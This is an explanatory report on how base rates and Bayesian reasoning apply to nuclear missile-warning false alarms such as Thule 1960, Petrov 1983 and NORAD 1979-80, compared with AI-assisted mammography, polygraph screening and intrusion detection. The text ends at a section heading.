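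The upper limit also rests on the doubtful assumption that all 24,000 days were independent trials with the same risk. Arsenals and leaders have changed, and the risks on different days of the same crisis depend heavily on each other. The record also has a selection effect, because a full nuclear war might have left few people to study it. Russia Matters recounts that General George Butler, who took over US Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", mostly the last. If he was right about the luck, the risk was higher than a count of zero attacks suggests.

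Another approach is to multiply the frequency of crises by the chance that a crisis leads to an attack. There have been enough crises to estimate their frequency roughly, but the chance that one leads to a nuclear attack is still a matter of judgement, since none has.

### Long-run rates and present beliefs

A leader who has just received an alarm needs to know how probable an attack seemed just before it, given everything known about that day. The long-run rate of attacks is a sensible starting point for that estimate but cannot replace it, because it averages over many days.

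Two officials can therefore disagree about the same alarm without either making an arithmetic mistake. An official who put the chance of attack at 1 in 100,000 before the alarm should now put it at about 1 percent. A colleague who thinks the adversary is desperate, and who started at 1 in 1,000, should now put it at about 50 percent. Their disagreement is about the adversary, so checking the sensors would resolve it only if the new evidence were strong enough to outweigh both starting estimates.

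Officials can still check whether an estimate of the daily chance of attack is plausible by working out what it implies over a longer period. A 1 in 1,000 chance each day implies a 31 percent chance of attack within a year. The daily estimate may be reasonable for a few weeks of a severe crisis, but someone who has held it through ten peaceful years should probably revise it.

Software that merges many sources can lead officials to count the same evidence twice. Suppose reports of troop movements lead an official to raise the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 990 would then raise it to about 50 percent. But if the software had already used those reports in deciding to sound the alarm, the official would be counting them twice, and 50 percent would be too high.

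A confidence score can be ambiguous. "99 percent" might mean that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, that it stays silent on 99 percent of days without an attack, or that an attack is 99 percent probable. Only the last is a predictive value, and it already includes an assumed base rate. Users need to know that base rate before they combine the score with their own view of the crisis.

### Should governments ignore alarms?

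Someone who has understood the base-rate fallacy might make the opposite mistake and argue as follows:

1. Attacks are rare.
2. Therefore most alarms are false.
3. Therefore governments should not act on alarms.

Attacks are rare in the long run, but an attack may not be so unlikely on the day an alarm sounds. Borning expects that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error in a time of great tension. He presents this as a danger, but Bayes' rule partly justifies it. In the table above, an alarm in a crisis is about nine times as likely to be real as one on an ordinary day, even though false alarms are ten times as common. The officers would make a mistake if they accounted for the higher risk of attack but not for the extra false alarms, because they would then put the chance that the alarm is real at 50 percent instead of 9.

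Step 2 also depends on an assumption about the strength of the evidence. Most alarms are false only if the likelihood ratio is smaller than the odds against an attack. If a second, equally good system with unrelated errors also gave an alarm, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 980,000 and the probability of attack on an ordinary day would be 91 percent. Real systems often share causes of error, so the true figure would be lower. But strong enough evidence can outweigh any prior except zero, which is the prior of an official who is completely certain that the adversary would never attack and whom no sensor data could persuade.

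The last step ignores differences in how much harm each response would do if the alarm were false. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American notes, but the inconvenience is small compared with the lives saved in a real fire. Under the earlier assumptions about nuclear responses, raising readiness makes sense when the probability of an attack is above 0.1 percent, and launching missiles only when it is above 99 percent. An alarm that implies a 1 percent chance of attack is therefore ten times the threshold for raising readiness, while even a 50 percent chance is far too low to justify a launch.

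US bombers offered a response of this kind. They could take off on ambiguous warning and be called back, which was impossible with missiles, as Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues explain in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon. In one false alarm, according to the early 1960s newspaper report *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, the bombers would have turned around unless they received a further order, and commanders would have had at least two hours to check the warning.

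Base rates are a good reason not to do anything irreversible in response to a single alarm on an ordinary day, but they don't justify doing nothing.

### The moon over Thule, 1960

On October 5, 1960, within days of becoming operational, the Thule radar detected the rising moon and set off an alarm at NORAD. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave. Ray writes in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history of the radar network, that the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time. Borning reports that the system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent".

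It is unclear what the 99.9 percent referred to. If it meant that only 0.1 percent of quiet days would set off such an alarm, then an alarm on an ordinary day would have raised the probability of attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 percent. Raising it to 99.9 percent would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 million. The radar had been working for only a few days, which was too short a record to justify that ratio.

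The best-known account of why NORAD dismissed the alarm comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted at length in *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013). Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, reasoned that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He also knew that the radar had been operational for only four days. The display that should have shown where the missiles would land showed nothing.

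Khrushchev's visit lowered the prior. If it made an attack 100 times less likely, the alarm would raise the probability only to about 1 in 10,000, below even the 0.1 percent readiness threshold. The radar was new, so false alarms might be frequent, which lowered the likelihood ratio. If the radar gave a false alarm one day in ten, the ratio would be about 10 instead of 990.

The missing impact points were also evidence. If 1 percent of real attacks and half of false alarms failed to produce impact points, their absence would divide the odds of an attack by 50. The probability that an alarm on an ordinary day was real would fall from 1 percent to 0.02 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the technical evidence could have been enough to judge the alarm false without Khrushchev.

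Official histories support that reading. Ray writes that NORAD treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed, and Wainstein and colleagues give the same reason for both NORAD and Strategic Air Command. Neither account of the incident mentions Khrushchev. A Time review of a television re-creation, published while Kennedy was president, also attributed the decision to the lack of launch and impact points. Slemon may still have asked about Khrushchev, since a short official summary could easily omit a conversation. But the story is weaker evidence for political judgement than its fame suggests.

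The mood in the command center is also uncertain. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that some accounts describe calm checking and others a "sense of panic". Sources even differ on the size of the apparent attack. The newspaper report mentions one missile, while Time mentions more than a hundred objects.

The incident is a reminder that when an AI warning system is new, its users have the least experience with it and don't know its false-alarm rate. After engineers stopped the moon from triggering alarms, electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment set off more, and later satellites and their fragments did too. Wright expects China to encounter similar surprises, perhaps during a period of tension, as it builds its own warning system.

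In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that automation is often brittle and lacks people's flexibility in responding to the wider context. Khrushchev's visit is an example of such context. Designers could include leaders' travel among a system's inputs, but with no past attacks to learn from, they would have to guess how much weight to give it, as Slemon did. An adversary who learned that the system considered leaders' travel could also exploit that.

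### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes tension as high at the time, partly because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm to be false. Investigators later blamed it on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

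Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alarm. He told the Washington Post that he "had a funny feeling in my gut" (reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2000) and that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also said that the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy, and that ground radar had found nothing. The gut feeling may have summed up the other reasons. Chatham House, a London research institute, attributes his intuition to his experience of patchy Soviet warning systems.

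These reasons are not equally good. Doubts about the satellites were sound, since an unreliable system has a high false-alarm rate and its alarms deserve less weight. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence against an attack in the first minutes, because Soviet radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing even if missiles were coming.

The strength of the five-missile argument depends on how an American attack would have begun. Suppose the alarm alone put the probability of an attack at 50 percent, and half of all false alarms would show so few missiles. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin that way, seeing five missiles lowers the probability to about 2 percent. But Soviet leaders also feared a strike aimed at the leadership, which might have used few weapons. If 1 in 5 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, the probability falls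 only to about 29 percent.

Petrov was far less certain than the popular story implies. In 2013 he said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the odds had been 50-50 and that he was never absolutely sure the alarm was false. By coincidence, the simple crisis calculation also gives 50 percent. He gave this figure 30 years later, so it may not be what he believed at the time. If it is, he reported a malfunction while thinking a real attack was as likely as not.

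However, Petrov was not deciding whether to launch. Peace Magazine notes that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. The BBC reports that Petrov then phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though other accounts say he decided not to notify his superiors. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's command center. It maintains that even if they had all believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missiles would have flown before nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

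If that is right, the Soviet Union required evidence strong enough to overcome almost any prior, and a mistake by Petrov would not have started a war by itself. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if told that an attack was under way. Soviet procedures support Podvig's view, but nobody knows how closely frightened leaders would have followed them.

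Petrov's judgement may not generalize well. He reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. That reasoning would not have helped identify the false alarm in the United States in November 1979, which showed 2,200 missiles, or the Thule alarm, if it really showed more than a hundred objects. It would also have led him to dismiss a small real attack as a malfunction. Doubting a new and unreliable system is a better general rule, although it helps less once the system has built up a good record.

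The good outcome doesn't prove that Petrov's decision was wise, since an officer who had dismissed every missile warning so far without thinking would also have a perfect record. Petrov believed that his civilian education had helped, and that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. That is plausible, but we can't know what another officer would have done that night. Petrov himself said in 2004 that "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism."

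Simulations could provide better evidence. Trainers could show many officers a mix of real and false attacks, including small real ones and large false ones, and count how often each officer was right about each kind. An officer who dismissed every alarm would look much worse than one who could tell real attacks from false ones.

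## What medical and security screening show about rare targets

Doctors, security agencies and network administrators also look for a few dangerous cases among large numbers of people or events. Some of them have measured how many they catch, which nobody can do for warning of nuclear attack. Breast screening is the clearest success, although most of its alarms are false. Searches for spies, hackers and terrorists have worked less well, for reasons that mostly apply to attack warning too.

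### Breast screening with AI

Sweden invites women for breast X-rays every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each set. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, enrolled from April 2021 to December 2022, to this double reading or to reading with the help of AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were told to view only after reading the images themselves.

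With AI, the radiologists called back 1,110 of 53,043 women for more tests, and 338 of those women had cancer. Without it, they called back 1,027 of 52,872, and 262 had cancer. False alarms were almost equal (772 with AI and 765 without), so the predictive value of a recall was higher with AI, at 30.5 percent compared with 25.5 percent. The radiologists also did 44 percent less reading with AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are the closest thing to a record of missed cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12 percent difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers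 in their group, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it, a statistically significant gain. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. This makes the higher hit rate hard to interpret, because early detection may save a life but leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

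The radiologists decided which women to recall. The software marked about 1 percent of examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of this group. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the human decision was important for keeping false alarms down. The risk scores in effect gave the radiologists a different base rate for each group of images. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and quicker to recall high-risk ones.

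Screening can tolerate many false recalls because better tests follow. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from a German study of 463,094 women. Out of every 1,000 women whose radiologists used AI, about 37 were recalled for more tests, about ten had a biopsy, and about seven had cancer. A recalled woman had an 18 percent chance of cancer, and a woman who went on to a biopsy had a 65 percent chance, so the tests in between raised the odds of cancer about eightfold. The radiologists chose when to use AI, which makes the study weaker evidence than the Swedish trial on what AI adds but doesn't affect the finding about follow-up tests.

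### Lie detectors and spies

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The US Department of Energy has used it to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test with a d′ of about 1.8, a higher accuracy than the evidence supports for polygraphs.

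If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, and only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that about 40 loyal employees failed, they would catch two spies and miss eight. The second threshold would classify more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing would lower the chance that an employee was a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

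Failing the strict polygraph test is about as strong evidence of spying as a recall in the Swedish trial of breast screening with AI is of cancer. The likelihood ratios are about 51 and 55. But only one in 20 employees who failed would be a spy, while three in 10 of the recalled women had cancer, because cancer was about eight times as common among the women screened as spies are in the example. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, as in the illustrative case, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 55 would be real about one time in 1,800.

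Nobody knows how accurate polygraph screening is in practice. The National Research Council reviewed 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about a specific event. An examiner looking for spies has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. The council also found that federal agencies did not collect their results in a form that would show how accurate the tests were.

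The council recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors screening for rare diseases usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and that no such test exists to check polygraph results. It also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions against people who had passed.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later narrowed its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. If those jobs made up a tenth of the total but included half the spies, the base rate among those tested would be five times as high, and there would be 90 percent fewer false alarms. But the program would miss the other half of the spies, because they would no longer be tested.

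### Computer break-ins

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If the software catches 70 percent of break-ins and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about 58 percent of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real, even if it catches every break-in. The office would then get 100 false alarms a day, and Axelsson thought everyone would ignore the alarms.

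His base rate, 2 in 100,000, is close to the 1 in 100,000 in the illustrative case. However, the office processes 100,000 events a day, so it would soon learn its false-alarm rate. A warning system that makes one decision a day would take 274 years to process as many.

Axelsson then compared his target with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target. Those that flagged anything unusual did much worse, although they are the ones meant to catch new kinds of attack. In a large test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detectors caught a much smaller share of attacks that were unfamiliar, as a first nuclear attack would be.

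Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that false-alarm rates had barely improved. Erbacher calculated that a typical research detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour on a large network, and that an organization would need some 147,000 analysts to check them. This assumes that the software judges every packet, or small unit of data, separately and that an analyst checks every alarm, which is not how real security teams work. In a survey he cites, 37 percent of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. The calculation shows why companies can't use these detectors as they are, but it is a poor guide to analysts' actual workload.

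Erbacher's criticism of how researchers measure performance is more damaging. He found at least five formulas called "false alarm rate", some of which counted missed attacks. In one test data set, 40 percent of the examples were attacks. If a detector with a 99 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate were run on those data, 98.5 percent of its alarms would be real, compared with 0.2 percent at Axelsson's base rate.

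Measurements from a working security center are rarer. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million alerts over four years at a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. Only 0.01 percent were related to successful attacks, and another 27 percent came from failed attempts. In 49 percent, the software correctly detected what it was looking for, but the cause was innocent. These figures come from one center with an unusually open network, so they may be quite different elsewhere.

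Better sensors would not remove these alerts, so their innocent explanations matter for attack warning. The Soviet submarine exercise of March 1980 led to a warning of the same kind. The Illinois center's analysts had far too many alarms, yet four of the 11 successful attacks in those years could not be detected from the network alerts.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how security staff respond to repeated false alarms by adding permanent exclusions to the rule that caused them. These exclusions accumulate. Each may be sensible when added, but it also creates a gap where a real attack could go undetected.

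Roelofs et al. (2024) combined many weak alerts in a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 known attacks with two false alarms. The 592 presumably exclude attacks that set off no alerts, so the true hit rate may be lower. Still, the result is strong evidence that a search can succeed despite a low base rate when the clues are good and there are hundreds of past attacks to test them on.

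### Terrorists in the data

The evidence on data mining for terrorists is much thinner. No government seems to have published the hit rate and false-alarm rate of such a program. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) instead analyzes a simple model. Software checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern on at least 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of a match on any one fact.

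The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular patterns chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the software accepts any 15 out of 1,000 patterns, and an innocent person matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, about 226 would match 15 or more.

Collecting more data produces more false alarms unless the threshold rises too. With 2,000 facts and the same threshold of 15, the software would flag about 83,000 innocent people instead of 226. A threshold of 24 would cut that number to about 120, but might miss terrorists. Pollanen argues that beyond a certain scale no threshold can make such a system work. The model can't support a claim that strong, because it leaves out how many matches a real terrorist would have.

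The same arithmetic applies to warning software that searches thousands of indicators for suspicious combinations, as the Pentagon's planned fusion tool might. An official told that 15 signs of war had appeared at once would need to know how many signs the software was monitoring to judge how alarming that was. Indicators also tend to change together. A large military exercise could affect dozens in a day, and Pollanen notes that such shared causes lead to more false alerts than his basic model predicts.

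### Why breast screening works

| Search | Share that are real targets | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, two radiologists | 6.7 in 1,000 | 73.8% | 1.5% | 25.5% | Randomized trial |
| Breast screening with AI | 7.9 in 1,000 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 30.5% | Randomized trial |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 16% | 0.5% | Worked example |
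| Polygraph, set for few false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 5% | Worked example |
| Office network | 2 in 100,000 | 70% | 0.001% | 58% | Axelsson's target |
| Illinois network | Unknown | At most 7 of 11 | Unknown | 0.01% | Four years of records |
| Terrorist data mining | Unknown | Unknown | 0.02% | Unknown | Mathematical model |

Breast screening has the highest measured predictive value of any program in the table, yet about seven in ten of its alarms are false. That is acceptable largely because a false alarm, which puts a woman through some worry and more tests, does far less harm than a missed cancer. Network security is similar. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security alerts, treats a false alarm as a waste of an analyst's time that does no direct harm to security, and its scoring gives detection nine times as much weight as precision.

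A second test limits the harm from false alarms. Doctors can do further imaging and a biopsy before considering surgery or chemotherapy. Security analysts also review alerts, but their review provides weaker evidence. According to *SIR-Bench*, experienced analysts recognize about 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. The odds that an alert is real therefore rise only about three to four and a half times when it survives their review.

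Radiologists also find out whether they were right, because pathologists examine the tissue and a cancer registry records many of the cases that screening missed. A spy who passes a polygraph, however, may never be discovered. Records help only if somebody checks them. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers found that it performed poorly. Their result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

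Finally, medical screening provides many cases to learn from. Most of the 16 radiologists in the Swedish trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year, which would include roughly 35 women with cancer. Even so, the trial's 175 or so interval cancers were too few to tell whether AI had really reduced them by 12 percent. There are no missed nuclear attacks on record, so analysts cannot compare two warning systems by their misses.

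### Where attack warning differs

McClelland defends the comparison between medicine and intelligence. Doctors and analysts both make quick judgments from incomplete and conflicting information, and no two cases are quite alike. He concedes that the analogy isn't perfect. How well it holds depends on whether the task is to detect a missile or to recognize an attack.

Missile detection has plenty of confirmed cases. If crews at the Colorado base see six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, as Hayes reports, they could test new software much as the Swedish radiologists did, by rolling a die before each session to decide whether to work with AI or without it. The old system could run in the background for safety, and the crews could later compare their decisions with other records of launches.

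A country trying to recognize a strategic attack on itself has no confirmed cases from the nuclear age to learn from, and the task requires a different kind of thinking from screening. Sánchez finds good evidence that AI helps doctors spot things in images, but not that it helps them with open-ended diagnosis. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this was a single trial with written cases, but the result is a reason not to assume that success with X-rays will carry over to judging a foreign government's intentions, however good the software is by itself.

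The number of decisions also matters. Screening spreads its mistakes over thousands of patients, and the last false recall does no more harm than the first. But a single mistaken launch could be a catastrophe that no number of later successes would make up for. If a government launched missiles in response to 1 percent of its false alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken launch after 100 false alarms would be 63 percent. The threshold formula still works for a single decision, but a government that sets its launch threshold too low may not get the chance to correct it.

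Unlike tumors, human targets can also adapt to avoid detection. The National Research Council feared that trained spies could control the responses that a polygraph measures, and Axelsson expected skilled intruders to vary their methods to avoid known patterns. A hit rate from a test in which nobody tries to fool the system may therefore overstate how well it would detect an attack by a capable state.

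The remaining difference is the time available to check an alarm. A woman recalled after screening can wait for her next appointment, and the Illinois analysts took an average of 53 days to investigate a successful attack, but a president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. Strategic warning is closer to medicine in this respect, since officials may have hours or days to look for more evidence.

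### The case for staged confirmation

Missile warning arguably already has a second test, since radar checks satellite reports and officers confer before anyone calls the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, thousands of routine conferences led to only four threat assessments and no missile attack conference. This resembles the German figures, in which 37 recalls led to ten biopsies and seven cancer diagnoses.

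Checking an attack warning with a second sensor resembles follow-up testing in medicine, but the second sensor must provide much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without one. If the chance of attack that day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. Raising that to 99 percent takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The tests between recall and biopsy in Germany had a ratio of about eight. A good radar might provide strong enough evidence, provided that its errors are independent of the satellites' errors.

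Doctors can also confirm a positive cancer screening result by examining tissue under a microscope. The nearest equivalent in missile warning is a nuclear explosion, which comes too late for a government that wants to launch under attack. The medical model is therefore more useful to states that expect enough of their weapons to survive a first strike, because only they can wait for that evidence.

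### Lessons for warning systems

Some screening practices don't depend on data from past attacks. Developers can test people and software together, as the Swedish researchers did, rather than the software alone. They can report the false-alarm rate with its formula, its unit and the base rate in the test data. A warning agency could follow the council's advice on the polygraph and treat an alarm as a reason to look further, perhaps while taking steps that are easy to reverse.

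Software could give officers a base rate along with each alert, as the risk scores did for the radiologists. It could calculate the rate for missile detections from how often similar signals had turned out to be real launches. The base rate for attacks would have to come from someone's judgment, and the display should make that clear.

Agencies should also keep a list of every kind of signal they have set the software to ignore, with the date and the reason. Exclusions that were harmless in peacetime may need review in a crisis, when the same signal is more likely to be part of an attack.

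## Missile-warning false alarms and the value of independent confirmation

Officers have usually identified false missile warnings by checking them against sources that the fault had not affected. This worked in the United States in 1979 and 1980. In Russia in 1995, a government office had information that would have settled the matter, but the radar operators never received it.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

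On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. A memoir by Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, describes a phone call reporting 2,200, but historians have since questioned whether that call belongs to this incident.

The computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

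NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the warning didn't match the data they were getting directly from the sensors. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and detected none, and the satellites, which were also working, had detected no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described these events in a memo that a White House aide forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

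Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, perhaps because it uses a different endpoint.

Nobody fully explained how the test data reached the live displays. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test on an offline backup system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". Brown nevertheless told President Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible.

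Four months later it happened twice in two days, both times during tests that a general was overseeing. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) says that on March 5 a radar's own computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. Staff recognized the mistake immediately. But the fault was in a worse place than November's because it affected the radar data, which officers had used in November to learn the truth.

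### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to three other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

In the early hours of June 3, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The staff phoned NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine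 missiles, and shortly afterward 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference set off precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

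NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It had added software to catch a repeat, but the software missed the false numbers when they came back on June 6, and the bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

The chip may not explain all of the false alarms. During a six-second episode on May 28, one command post's screen showed 9,000 missiles, and on June 6 the Pentagon's showed six. A chip that replaced zeros with 2s would not produce a 9 or a 6. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again.

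NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped its staff recognize the error, but it also meant they couldn't see what they were sending to everyone else. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line checks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

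The warnings at the three command posts all came from one faulty component, so they did not independently confirm one another. The fault was easier to spot because it was random, which made the warnings differ between posts. If it had sent the same plausible number to all three, officers would have had only one of their three clues left, the lack of any warning from the sensors.

People who studied these alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

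Hart and Goldwater were right that many steps remained between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, points out that officers might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The sensors would have detected those launches, and officers would have lost their quickest way of dismissing the false warning. Such a coincidence was plausible, because Soviet submarines had fired four missiles in an exercise less than three months before the June alarms.

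### A research rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, whose speed and flight path resembled those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to explode a single warhead high above Russia and blind the radars before the main attack.

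The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, along with the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. Submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. The Russians had ten minutes to make a decision, and they took about eight to work out that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. How seriously Yeltsin considered firing is unknown.

The scientists had told some 30 countries about the launch in advance, including Russia, but the Russian foreign ministry had not passed the notice to the military.

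Unlike the American computers, the Russian radar had detected a real rocket, so a satellite with a view of the launch would have confirmed the detection. Adding a different kind of sensor protects against a fault in the first one, but not against misinterpreting a real launch. To interpret this one correctly, the officers needed evidence about where the rocket was going and why someone had fired it.

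### What the official counts include

Hart and Goldwater's figures for warning conferences are the best official record of how often the US system raised an alarm. The senators recorded 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. Conferences about possible threats to North America also became more frequent, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. The senators didn't explain the increase. Officers also called routine conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor, so the routine totals reflect how the system was run as well as what it detected.

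The four threat assessment conferences had four different causes:

- On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. William Odom, the White House aide who forwarded Brown's memo, was woken by a phone call and later wondered how he should have used the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).
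- On November 9, 1979, it was the test data.
- In March 1980, it was the Soviet submarine exercise. The area where one missile might land took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. That conference ended after five minutes.
- On June 3, 1980, it was the chip.

Four conferences in 547 days is one every 137 days, or false alarms on about 0.7 percent of days. If there would also have been a conference on 99 percent of days with an attack, and the chance of attack on an ordinary day was 1 in 100,000, then a conference on an ordinary day had about a 1 in 740 chance of being about a real attack. The chance would be far smaller if every lesser conference about a possible threat were counted as an alarm.

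The counts are also incomplete and, in one case, disputed. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by computer or communications faults, though its spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year. The May 28 episode doesn't appear because it led to no conference. GAO lists June 6 as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Brown's memo describes only a display conference that day, and the Senate report's list of four omits the date. The figures include no missed attacks because no attacks occurred.

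Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, cite display-conference numbers for 1977 to 1983 but found little public data for the decades since, or for the Soviet Union and Russia. GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued despite the repairs, according to the summary in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### Why agreement is strong evidence

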